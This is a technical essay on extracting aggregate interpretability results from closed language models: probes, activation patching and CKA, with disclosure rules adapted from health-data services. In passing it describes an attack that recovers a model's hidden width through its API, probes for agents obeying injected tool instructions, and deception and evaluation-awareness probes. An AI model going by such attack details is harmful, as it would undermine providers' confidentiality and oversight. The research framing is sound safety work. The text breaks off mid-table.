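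OpenMined's software has already returned differentially private results from companies' systems. In a project that ended in 2023, four outside researchers used it to study logs from the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and DailyMotion. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* explains that the logs contained proprietary business information as well as personal data. It describes a guarantee that the results wouldn't leak information about individuals, but the companies' own secrets had no comparable mathematical protection.

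Interpretability researchers also choose their inputs, whereas epidemiologists have to work with the patients in the registry. A researcher could submit the same prompt 1,000 times. The average activation would pass any minimum count in the table above, and it would equal the activation for that one prompt. A provider therefore has to count distinct inputs, and prompts that differ by a comma shouldn't count as distinct. It should also count prompts or documents instead of tokens, since one long document can contain thousands of tokens.

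Health researchers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. *dsOMOP*, which connects DataSHIELD to a common format for clinical databases, notes that DataSHIELD's data traditionally had one record per person, while databases in the clinical format hold many, so ten records might come from a single patient. For a language model, a program can count the distinct inputs during the job, so the provider's staff don't need to see the researcher's test data. Requiring a minimum number of distinct inputs prevents raw activations from being released as an average, but it also hides features that fire on very few inputs.

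Other rules work badly for model providers, or even get the risks backwards. Preen and colleagues reproduce a scheme that sorts statistics into 14 groups with similar risks. It classes means as unsafe, because a mean may describe a very small group, and regression coefficients as safe, because a coefficient usually reveals nothing about any one person. For a model provider, coefficients are often riskier than means. The weights of a linear probe are regression coefficients, and they identify a direction in the model's internal space, while the mean of 500 right-or-wrong scores gives only an accuracy.

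DataSHIELD's limit on regressions would block the probe job. With 1,500 training statements, the limit allows 495 parameters, but a linear probe on this layer has 8,193. The researcher would need at least 24,828 statements, even if the job returned only an accuracy. The limit makes sense for weights, because when a probe has far more parameters than training examples, its weights can be little more than a mixture of the training activations. It makes less sense for an accuracy measured on separate test statements. A provider could allow the fit, release the accuracy and apply the limit only when a researcher asks for the weights.

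Output checkers also have less experience with trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure health-data services had built their checks around tables and graphs that a person can read, and lacked mature processes for trained models. Course material from Safe Researcher Training (2025) still describes this as a developing area. A list of 8,193 probe weights is small for a trained model, but a checker still can't judge it by eye.

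Even the dominance rules need changes, since they are designed for positive contributions. SACRO sends any output with negative values to a human reviewer because its tests aren't well defined for them. Activations and patching effects are often negative, so without adapted tests, people would have to review a large share of interpretability results. Comparing contributions by absolute size would be a simple start.

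### The shape of a result

A model's width is a single whole number that is the same for every input, so it would pass any test of size or averaging, but companies keep it confidential. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the widths of several OpenAI models from the outside. Their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is the research behind Charnock and colleagues' warning about token probabilities.

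The method depends on the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the model's width, which is the number of values in that activation. LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of at most 8,192, so its 32,000 scores for a prompt contain at most 8,192 independent pieces of information. As someone collects score lists for more prompts, the number of independent lists grows until it reaches the width and then stops. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, it stopped at 2,048, the model's true width.

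Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They reconstructed the scores from the limited information the public interface returned and used them to find each model's width. OpenAI confirmed all five widths. Finding the width cost about $1 for the smallest model and $800 for the most expensive. They published the widths of three older models (1,024, 2,048 and 1,536), but OpenAI asked them not to publish those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

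This work shows that the number of entries in a result can be valuable information, whatever their values. For example, a researcher who receives a mean activation can find the model's width by counting the entries. The work is not evidence that a table of probe accuracies would leak a model's weights. It used scores for individual prompts, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

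The provider's own limits can also reveal the model's width. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of scores a user can obtain for each prompt, and noted that the cap must not depend on the width, or anyone who learned the cap would also learn the width. An output rule that allowed "up to 8,191 numbers" would have the same flaw, but a round limit such as 1,000 would not.

Component names also reveal architecture, however many inputs the researcher averages over. For health data, OpenSAFELY's *permitted outputs policy* similarly bars results that could identify a doctor's practice or a local authority, as well as those that could identify a patient. A model provider could replace layer numbers with rough depths or use made-up labels for heads, but this would help only if the interface also hid the real names. If the provider has already shared the architecture, the names in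 an edge list reveal nothing new about it, and the provider need only decide whether the scores and connections may leave its machines.

Limiting the form of results is not enough to protect confidential information. Unrestricted code can encode raw values in a permitted number, so providers need to review the code as well as the output. Many individually harmless answers can also together reveal something the provider meant to keep secret.

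DataSHIELD addresses the risk of accumulated answers by keeping a permanent log of every command, which only the institution holding the data can read. Avraam and colleagues explain that a multi-step attack can leave a recognisable pattern in the log, but a single-step attack looks like ordinary analysis, so the developers have to fix the function that allows it. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that a malicious user might be able to reconstruct some individual records, but reports that no real attack of this kind is known. It describes the system's protection as mainly organisational, with no formal guarantee against the worst case. An AI provider could similarly keep a record of everything it has released about a model and check each new result against it.

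## Is a probe's accuracy enough to show what a model represents?

Even the strict output rule lets researchers take a probe's accuracy off the provider's machines. They usually want it to support a conclusion about the model, such as that layer 40 represents whether a statement is true, but a probe can score well for other reasons.

### Fitting and scoring inside the provider's system

A linear probe has one weight for each entry in the activation, plus a constant. To score an activation x, the code multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and then adds the constant:

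score = w · x + b

The list of weights, w, is a direction in the model's internal space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind fit probes this way on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt.

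Besides the training and test examples, the code needs separate validation examples to choose a layer and a threshold. A probe job usually returns some of these results:

| Result | Definition | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test examples that the probe labels correctly | 1 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half | 1 |
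| Error rates at a fixed threshold | Share of negative examples above the threshold (false positives) and share of positive examples not above it (false negatives) | 2 |
| Calibration | For each band of predicted probabilities, the share of examples that are actually positive | About 10 |
| Layer sweep | Accuracy or AUROC of a separate probe at each layer | 80 in an 80-layer model |
| Transfer | Accuracy or AUROC on a dataset that the probe didn't train on | 1 per pair of datasets |

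All of these can leave the provider's machines without any loss to the researcher. The layer sweep names layers, so it needs the moderate rule. Each calibration band must contain enough examples.

AUROC is popular because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this also limits what it can establish. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe for predicting whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of examples, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe examples with the highest scores. Gao calculates that researchers need at least 59 independent safe cases to set a threshold that will keep false alarms to 5 percent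 with 95 percent confidence.

A low score can also mislead, because the probe may have had too few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models with between 32 and a million labels each. On a task about true and false statements, one type of probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on a model with 72 billion. An outside researcher can check for this by requesting the score at several training set sizes, which adds only a few numbers to the result.

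### A precise accuracy that misleads

Suppose the truth probe gets 1,880 of 2,000 test statements right, an accuracy of 0.94. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.5. The 95 percent interval is narrow:

0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.94 ± 0.01

Suppose that in 1,800 of these statements, all the true ones are longer than 20 words and all the false ones are shorter than 10. The other 200 are all 15 words long, and half of them are true. The training statements follow the same pattern.

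| Test statements | Number | Probe correct | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length predicts the label | 1,800 | 1,764 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| All 15 words long | 200 | 116 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,880 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Classifying the statements by word count alone would do slightly better than the probe. On the 200 statements where length doesn't help, the probe's interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.65, so there is only weak evidence that it picked up anything related to truth. The narrow interval around 0.94 accounts for luck in which statements ended up in the test set, but not for a flaw that all the statements share. A larger test set with the same flaw would make the interval even narrower.

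A researcher with access to individual scores would have a good chance of noticing. The probe made 120 errors, and 84 of them (70 percent) were on statements of exactly 15 words, which make up only a tenth of the test set. A researcher who receives only the 0.94 can't see this pattern. The provider could release the breakdown by length, since it is itself an aggregate, but the researcher would have to think to ask for it, ideally before the job ran.

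The breakdown doesn't settle the question either, since the 200 statements might just be harder. A better test is to train a new probe on statements where length and truth are unrelated and see whether accuracy recovers.

### Controls that are aggregates themselves

Several checks on a probe return only one or two numbers. The simplest is to shuffle the labels among the distinct statements and refit the probe. The probe should then score about 0.5 on the test set. A clearly higher score suggests that some statements appear in both the training and test sets.

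*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed this idea for probes that label words. The paper studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that identified each word's part of speech. Its control task gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising each word's label. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

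A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3 percent, but it could have achieved this largely by memorising, since it also scored 92.8 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change the conclusions drawn from comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

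*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. Activations usually contain the word's identity, so a high control score may come from the model as well as from the probe's capacity to memorise.

A bigger problem is that selectivity can be high even when most of it comes from a different property. In the length example, shuffling the labels would bring the accuracy down to about 0.5, so the probe's selectivity would be 0.44, and nearly all of that would come from length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the model encodes the property.

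A more targeted control shuffles labels only within groups that share the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depended partly on the state's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffled labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and position alone can't explain these gaps.

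In the length example, shuffling labels among statements of equal length would leave the 1,800 labels unchanged. The control probe would score about 0.98 on those statements and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.93 overall, which would shrink the real probe's lead to 0.01.

Researchers can run a text-only baseline without the provider's help. They train a text classifier on the same statements, using only the words or the length, and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't contain information that the full input lacks. A probe that beats the text classifier shows that the model has made some information easier to extract. If the two do equally well, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model has done more than copy the words into its activations.

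Wu and Wei found that on many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part that determines the label. For instance, two statements about the same man differ only in whether he served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. Using minimal pairs removes many shortcuts before the job runs, which reduces the need to look at individual scores later.

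When examples come from several datasets, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends also measuring how well a probe can predict which dataset each example came from. If a probe can predict the dataset as well as the property of interest, the probe for that property may have learned only to recognise the dataset.

### What recent studies learned from aggregates

A real case resembles the length example. Several studies had used probes to argue that models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that the probes were detecting the layout of test questions, such as multiple-choice options. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests, and matched their lengths. It recognised 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions.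 Then she had ordinary requests rewritten to look like benchmark questions, and the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. A new probe, trained on data in which layout and purpose were unrelated, classified 7.2 percent of them as tests.

Each of these figures is a rate over a group of prompts, so a provider could release all of them under an aggregates-only rule. Devbunova also had to remove answers that some of the rewritten questions accidentally included. An outside researcher could do that too, because it requires reading only the prompts, not the activations.

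Deception probes have a similar weakness. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published several probes meant to detect deception by a model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested these and other earlier probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three open models, which answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther. In the first test, the false answers could be identified from the system prompt (the instructions that set the model's role). In the second, true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. The third used questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it.

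The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Probe | Different system prompts | Same role-play prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the answers the wrong way round. The two older probes seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to remove that shortcut, so its perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive than it looks. They expect that there are other shortcuts they haven't found.

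They reached these conclusions from AUROCs, so they could have reached them even if only aggregate statistics were allowed to leave the provider's machines. People also read individual responses to check the dataset, but anyone who can query a closed model can do that.

In a study involving a closed commercial model, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Their simplest linear probe had a weighted error of 6.18 percent across all the test sets but missed 99.13 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The overall figure gave little sign of this failure because the weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of text, instead of averaging over the whole prompt, missed only 3.03 percent of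 the same attacks.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure by reporting error rates for each dataset separately, which an outside researcher could also do. They suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors, but confirming this would require reading the prompts that the probe got wrong. Even an outside researcher who wrote the prompts wouldn't know which ones to read, because a list of the errors is a per-example result and can't leave the provider's machines.

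A single number can sometimes replace such a list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, compares a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate classifier models. It reports the rank correlation between their predictions, which measures how similarly two systems order the same examples. The classifiers' errors were more independent of the probe's errors than of each other's, which is a good reason to combine the probe with a classifier. The correlation is enough to choose a combination, but it doesn't show which attacks each system misses.

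Other findings did come from individual scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, and they report that the probes generalised well from synthetic to real data. However, a LessWrong post of the same title describes faults that the researchers found by trying to fool the probes. One probe gave a high-stakes score to a sentence about someone taking a food delivery through an emergency exit, which suggested that words like "emergency" were raising the probe's scores. With only aggregates, a researcher would have to think of this in advance and test a group of harmless sentences with alarming words. The post also reports that the probes consistently underestimated the stakes, which a calibration table could have shown.

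*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also reports that probes flagged responses that weren't deceptive. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised AUROC by 0.108, while the best single probe raised it by 0.032. A breakdown by type of deception is therefore worth requesting even when the overall score is good.

Testing a probe on new datasets is useful, but it can miss a shortcut that all the datasets share. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two, yet the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the surface structure of the answers. Transfer can also depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a truth probe trained on arithmetic performed differently on factual statements when the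 prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct.

### When the direction stays inside

A provider that follows the strict or moderate rule wouldn't release the probe's weights, so the researcher never gets the direction. They can't publish it for others to check, or compare it later with a direction someone else has found. They also can't take it away to use for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

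Some of this can still happen on the provider's machines. If the provider stores the direction between jobs, a later job can use it for steering and return an aggregate, such as how often the model then refuses a request. The code can also compare two stored directions, u and v, and return their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. But it treats all directions in the model's internal space as equally important, although activations vary much more along some than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that its data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this with the covariance matrix of the test activations, Σ:

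cos_Σ(u, v) = (uᵀΣv) ÷ (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

If a model had only two dimensions, its activations might have a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, with no covariance. Probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would then look unrelated by ordinary cosine, which is 0. Their Mahalanobis cosine would be (100 − 1) ÷ (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98, because both probes depend almost entirely on the first dimension and would rank most examples in nearly the same order. For a real layer, the code would need the full covariance matrix, with its 33.6 million distinct numbers, but only one number, the cosine, would leave the provider's machines.

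Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, used three open models and 24 datasets to test how well the Mahalanobis cosine and the ordinary cosine track transfer between datasets. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC in every setting, while a fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 percent. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) later reported a correlation of 0.86 between the ordinary cosine and transfer AUROC, but from only six pairs.

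The Mahalanobis cosine requires labelled examples from the second dataset, and with those a researcher could measure transfer directly. It is therefore more useful for checking whether two probes have nearly the same direction. Ying and colleagues also found that it works less well when the reference direction is the difference between two average activations, a common alternative to a fitted probe.

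Cosines can be used to estimate a model's width, because the average squared cosine between random directions is one divided by the width. A provider that keeps the width secret should therefore refuse jobs that return many cosines.

### Comparing whole layers

Researchers sometimes want to know whether two layers, or two models, represent a set of inputs in a similar way overall. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. The code runs the same n inputs through both layers and puts the activations into two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. It subtracts each column's average, then calculates:

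CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a table. For two layers of width 8,192, YᵀX has about 67 million entries, but the sum of their squares is one number. The final score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two layers have the same pattern of similarities between inputs.

For example, suppose layer X has one neuron, with values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs. Layer Y has two neurons, one with the same values and one with 1, −2 and 1. Each neuron's values already average zero, so they need no centering. YᵀX contains 2 and 0, so the numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is 4. ‖XᵀX‖ is 2 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.32, so the denominator is their product, about 12.65, and CKA is 4 ÷ 12.65 ≈ 0.32. CKA is below 1 because the layers share one pattern but Y also has a stronger one that X lacks.

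CKA stays the same if someone rotates either layer's coordinates or multiplies all its values by a constant, and it can compare layers of different widths. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, where older measures failed. An outside researcher could use it to test a stand-in model by sending the stand-in's activations with the job and having the code compare them with the closed model's activations on the same inputs. A high score would be some evidence that the stand-in is suitable for developing the code.

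Comparing every pair of layers in an 80-layer model would produce 3,160 scores, more than the moderate rule's cap of 1,000. Using only every fourth layer would reduce this to 190.

A CKA score can be meaningless if it is computed on too few inputs. With only two inputs, any two layers that distinguish them have a CKA of exactly 1, because there is only one difference to compare. Even with more than two inputs, standard estimates can be too high when the inputs are few and the layers are wide. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists an unbiased variant. The score also depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so two layers can have a high CKA even if only one contains a weak signal that a probe for truth would need.

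## Do patching effects keep their meaning when they are averaged?

A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but the model might never use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by changing an activation and measuring how the answer changes. Researchers usually report patching results as averages over many prompts, so most of these results could leave the provider's machines. But an average can hide effects that differ from prompt to prompt.

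### From three runs to one number

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the model's activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation, such as layer 40's at the end of the landmark's name, with the one from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

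To measure the move, the code takes the model's unnormalised scores (logits) for the two answers and subtracts one from the other:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

The patching effect is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) ÷ (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The effect is (0 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference between the corrupted and clean runs. Effects can also be negative or greater than 1.

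For n pairs of prompts with effects e₁ to eₙ and standard deviation s, the job can return two numbers:

mean effect = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

standard error = s ÷ √n

With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.01. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, but researchers often build many pairs from a few words. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), for example, builds its subject-verb sentences from 47 noun pairs and 8 prepositions. A safer method is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the mean each time. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) redraws its source prompts 1,000 times to get a 95 percent interval. Code on the provider's machines could do the same and return only the two ends of the interval.

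### What a grid of averages can show

Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and token position, or for every attention head, and plot the average effects. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes such sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs as normal research practice. The 800-number grid that the moderate output rule allows is therefore close to what researchers would publish anyway.

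The direction of the patch matters, so one grid may not be enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, from noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Suppose the model needs two components to give the right answer. Restoring one alone doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it, so only noising finds them. If either component is enough, only denoising finds them. The two grids together have 1,600 numbers, so a researcher limited to 1,000 could test every other layer in both directions.

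The choice of output measure can also hide a component. Zhang and Nanda studied two attention heads in GPT-2 small that push the model away from the right answer. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, they missed one of the heads, because that probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run and no patch could lower it by more than that. They found both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor. But the logit difference can rise just because a patch lowers the wrong answer's score, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score too. An outside researcher should request the average of each score in the same job, since they can't calculate it later without the individual outputs.

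### Estimating effects from gradients

The 800-number grid needs one patched run per cell for each pair of prompts, or 800,000 patched runs for 1,000 pairs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching at Industrial Scale*, a post by Nanda, gives the formula:

estimated change in LD = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g

Here a_clean and a_corrupted are the activations from the two runs, and g is the gradient of LD (its sensitivity to each entry of the activation), calculated on the corrupted run. The code multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and adds the results. If two entries change by 2 and −1 and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing the estimate by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts it on the same scale as before.

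For each pair, this takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients and uses about as much compute as two more runs. A thousand pairs therefore take about as much compute as 4,000 ordinary runs. The provider has to allow access to gradients.

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect by assuming that the output changes linearly with the activation. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. A researcher with access only to the residual stream should therefore run exact patches. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that, for individual connections between components, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in exact effects.

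The errors may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in a test on GPT-2, and proposes correcting the estimates with a small number of exact patches. A remote job could patch a random sample of components exactly and return the mean absolute error. *AtP* (2024) similarly uses random subsets to bound the effects that the estimate missed.

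### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, so it needs no second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. The code can use the average without sending it off the provider's machines. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) similarly inserts average activations from clean runs into runs on corrupted prompts, and scores each attention head by the average change in the probability of the expected answer.

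Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so only 30 percent of the original effect was visible.

A steering strength curve shows how the output changes as the code pushes an activation further in a chosen direction. In Liu and Chen's version, the new activation is

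h + α(μ_source − μ_target)

where h is the original activation, μ_source and μ_target are the average activations for two groups of prompts, and α sets the strength. For ten values of α, the job could return ten numbers, each the share of prompts on which the answer switches.

Interchange intervention accuracy tests a proposed explanation of how the model works. Suppose a researcher thinks that layer 20 stores whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The code copies the layer-20 activation from a sentence about one key into a sentence about several keys. If the explanation is right, the model should switch from "are" to "is". *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the accuracy as the share of such swaps in which the model and the proposed explanation give the same output. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.90. This number can leave the provider's machines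 even under the strict rule.

### Positions have to match

Each cell in a patching grid averages the effects at one token position, such as the fourth. The average is meaningful only if the fourth token has the same role in every prompt. Templates can ensure this. In prompts built like "The keys near the cabinet", the fourth token is always the second "the" if each word before it is a single token. Zhang and Nanda replace words only with others that have the same number of tokens. In natural text, the fourth token could be a verb in one prompt and a comma in the next, so the average would mix unrelated measurements.

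An outside researcher may not know exactly how a closed model splits words into tokens. During the job, the code can compare the token lengths of the two prompts in each pair, drop pairs whose lengths differ, and return the number dropped.

For natural text, researchers can average effects by token role instead of position. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* groups the tokens of the question separately from filler such as line breaks and indentation. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) adds tokens to the start of a prompt, so it matches the remaining tokens by content before patching. An outside researcher can mark these roles in their own prompts before submitting the job. Averaging by role loses some detail, because an effect for the whole question doesn't show which word mattered.

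### Patches that put the model in an unnatural state

A patch combines an activation from one run with the rest of another run, which the model might never do by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range. It notes that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. Steering curves have the same problem at high strengths.

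Causal tracing, an influential early version of patching from Meng and colleagues (2022), corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as replacing words did. They suspected that the noise was disrupting the model's normal processing, and found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Certain attention heads normally gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they gave 0.26 to it and 0.21 to the other name. An outside researcher could have found the same problem under an aggregates-only rule, because these figures are averages.

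Replacing words avoids the noise, but can still put the model in an unnatural state. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching effect also includes interactions, because the effect of one component depends on the state of the others. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example from patching activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. One patch lowered the base model's score to −0.48, while the fine-tuned model scored −0.04, so the patch moved the score by more than the whole difference between the models. A job can flag such cases by returning the share of scaled effects above 1.

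Liu and Chen tested whether a patch can produce the right answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four open models that stayed inactive on ordinary test prompts but could become active after an intervention. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how unusual a patched activation looked did worse than chance at identifying these false successes, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

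Another test, which worked better, kept neurons in later layers within the range they had in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. By this measure, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions in the unmodified models depended on abnormal activity. That is reassuring, but the test missed nearly all false successes in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. It caught at most 2.6 percent of those, compared with 80 to 94 percent when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range.

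The risk is greater when an algorithm searches for a direction that makes the intervention succeed. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways of the more detectable kind were available, 81 to 100 percent of one such algorithm's successes depended mainly on them. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore little evidence about the normal mechanism if the direction came from this kind of search. The researcher can request the share of successes that fail Liu and Chen's test, but neither that share nor the individual activations would settle whether the successes reflect the normal mechanism.

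### Two ways to average a ratio

The scaled effect divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If some gaps are much smaller than others, the average depends on when the code divides. It can average the ratios or divide the total recovery by the total gap:

average of ratios = [(r₁ ÷ g₁) + … + (rₙ ÷ gₙ)] ÷ n

ratio of totals = (r₁ + … + rₙ) ÷ (g₁ + … + gₙ)

Here r is the amount that a patch recovers and g is the gap. Two pairs are enough to show the difference:

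| Pair | Gap | Amount recovered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Average of ratios | | | 0.75 |
| Ratio of totals | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.52 |

The average of ratios counts both pairs equally, even though the model barely distinguished the prompts in pair B. The ratio of totals gives more weight to pairs with large gaps. If a third pair had a gap of 0.01 and a recovery of 0.1, its ratio would be 10. The average of ratios would rise to 3.83, while the ratio of totals would rise only to 0.57.

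This also happens in real data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a similar ratio that measures how well part of a model reproduces the whole model's behaviour. They found that extremely bad scores on individual prompts often came from how the ratio was defined, and were worst where the model's behaviour was weak.

Someone who could see the individual effects would quickly notice a ratio of 10. An outside researcher, who cannot, should request both averages and treat a large difference between them as a sign that small gaps are distorting the result. The code can also exclude pairs with small gaps and return the number of pairs left. Liu and Chen, for instance, kept only pairs that the model answered correctly with an absolute logit difference above 1. Excluding these pairs makes the ratios more stable, but limits the conclusion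 to prompts on which the model has a clear preference.

### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose patching one attention head has an effect of +0.6 on 500 pairs and −0.5 on another 500. The mean is

(500 × 0.6 − 500 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.05

which makes the head look almost idle. Here is how it compares with a head whose effect is 0.05 on every pair:

| Statistic | Opposite effects | Effect always 0.05 |
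|---|---|---|
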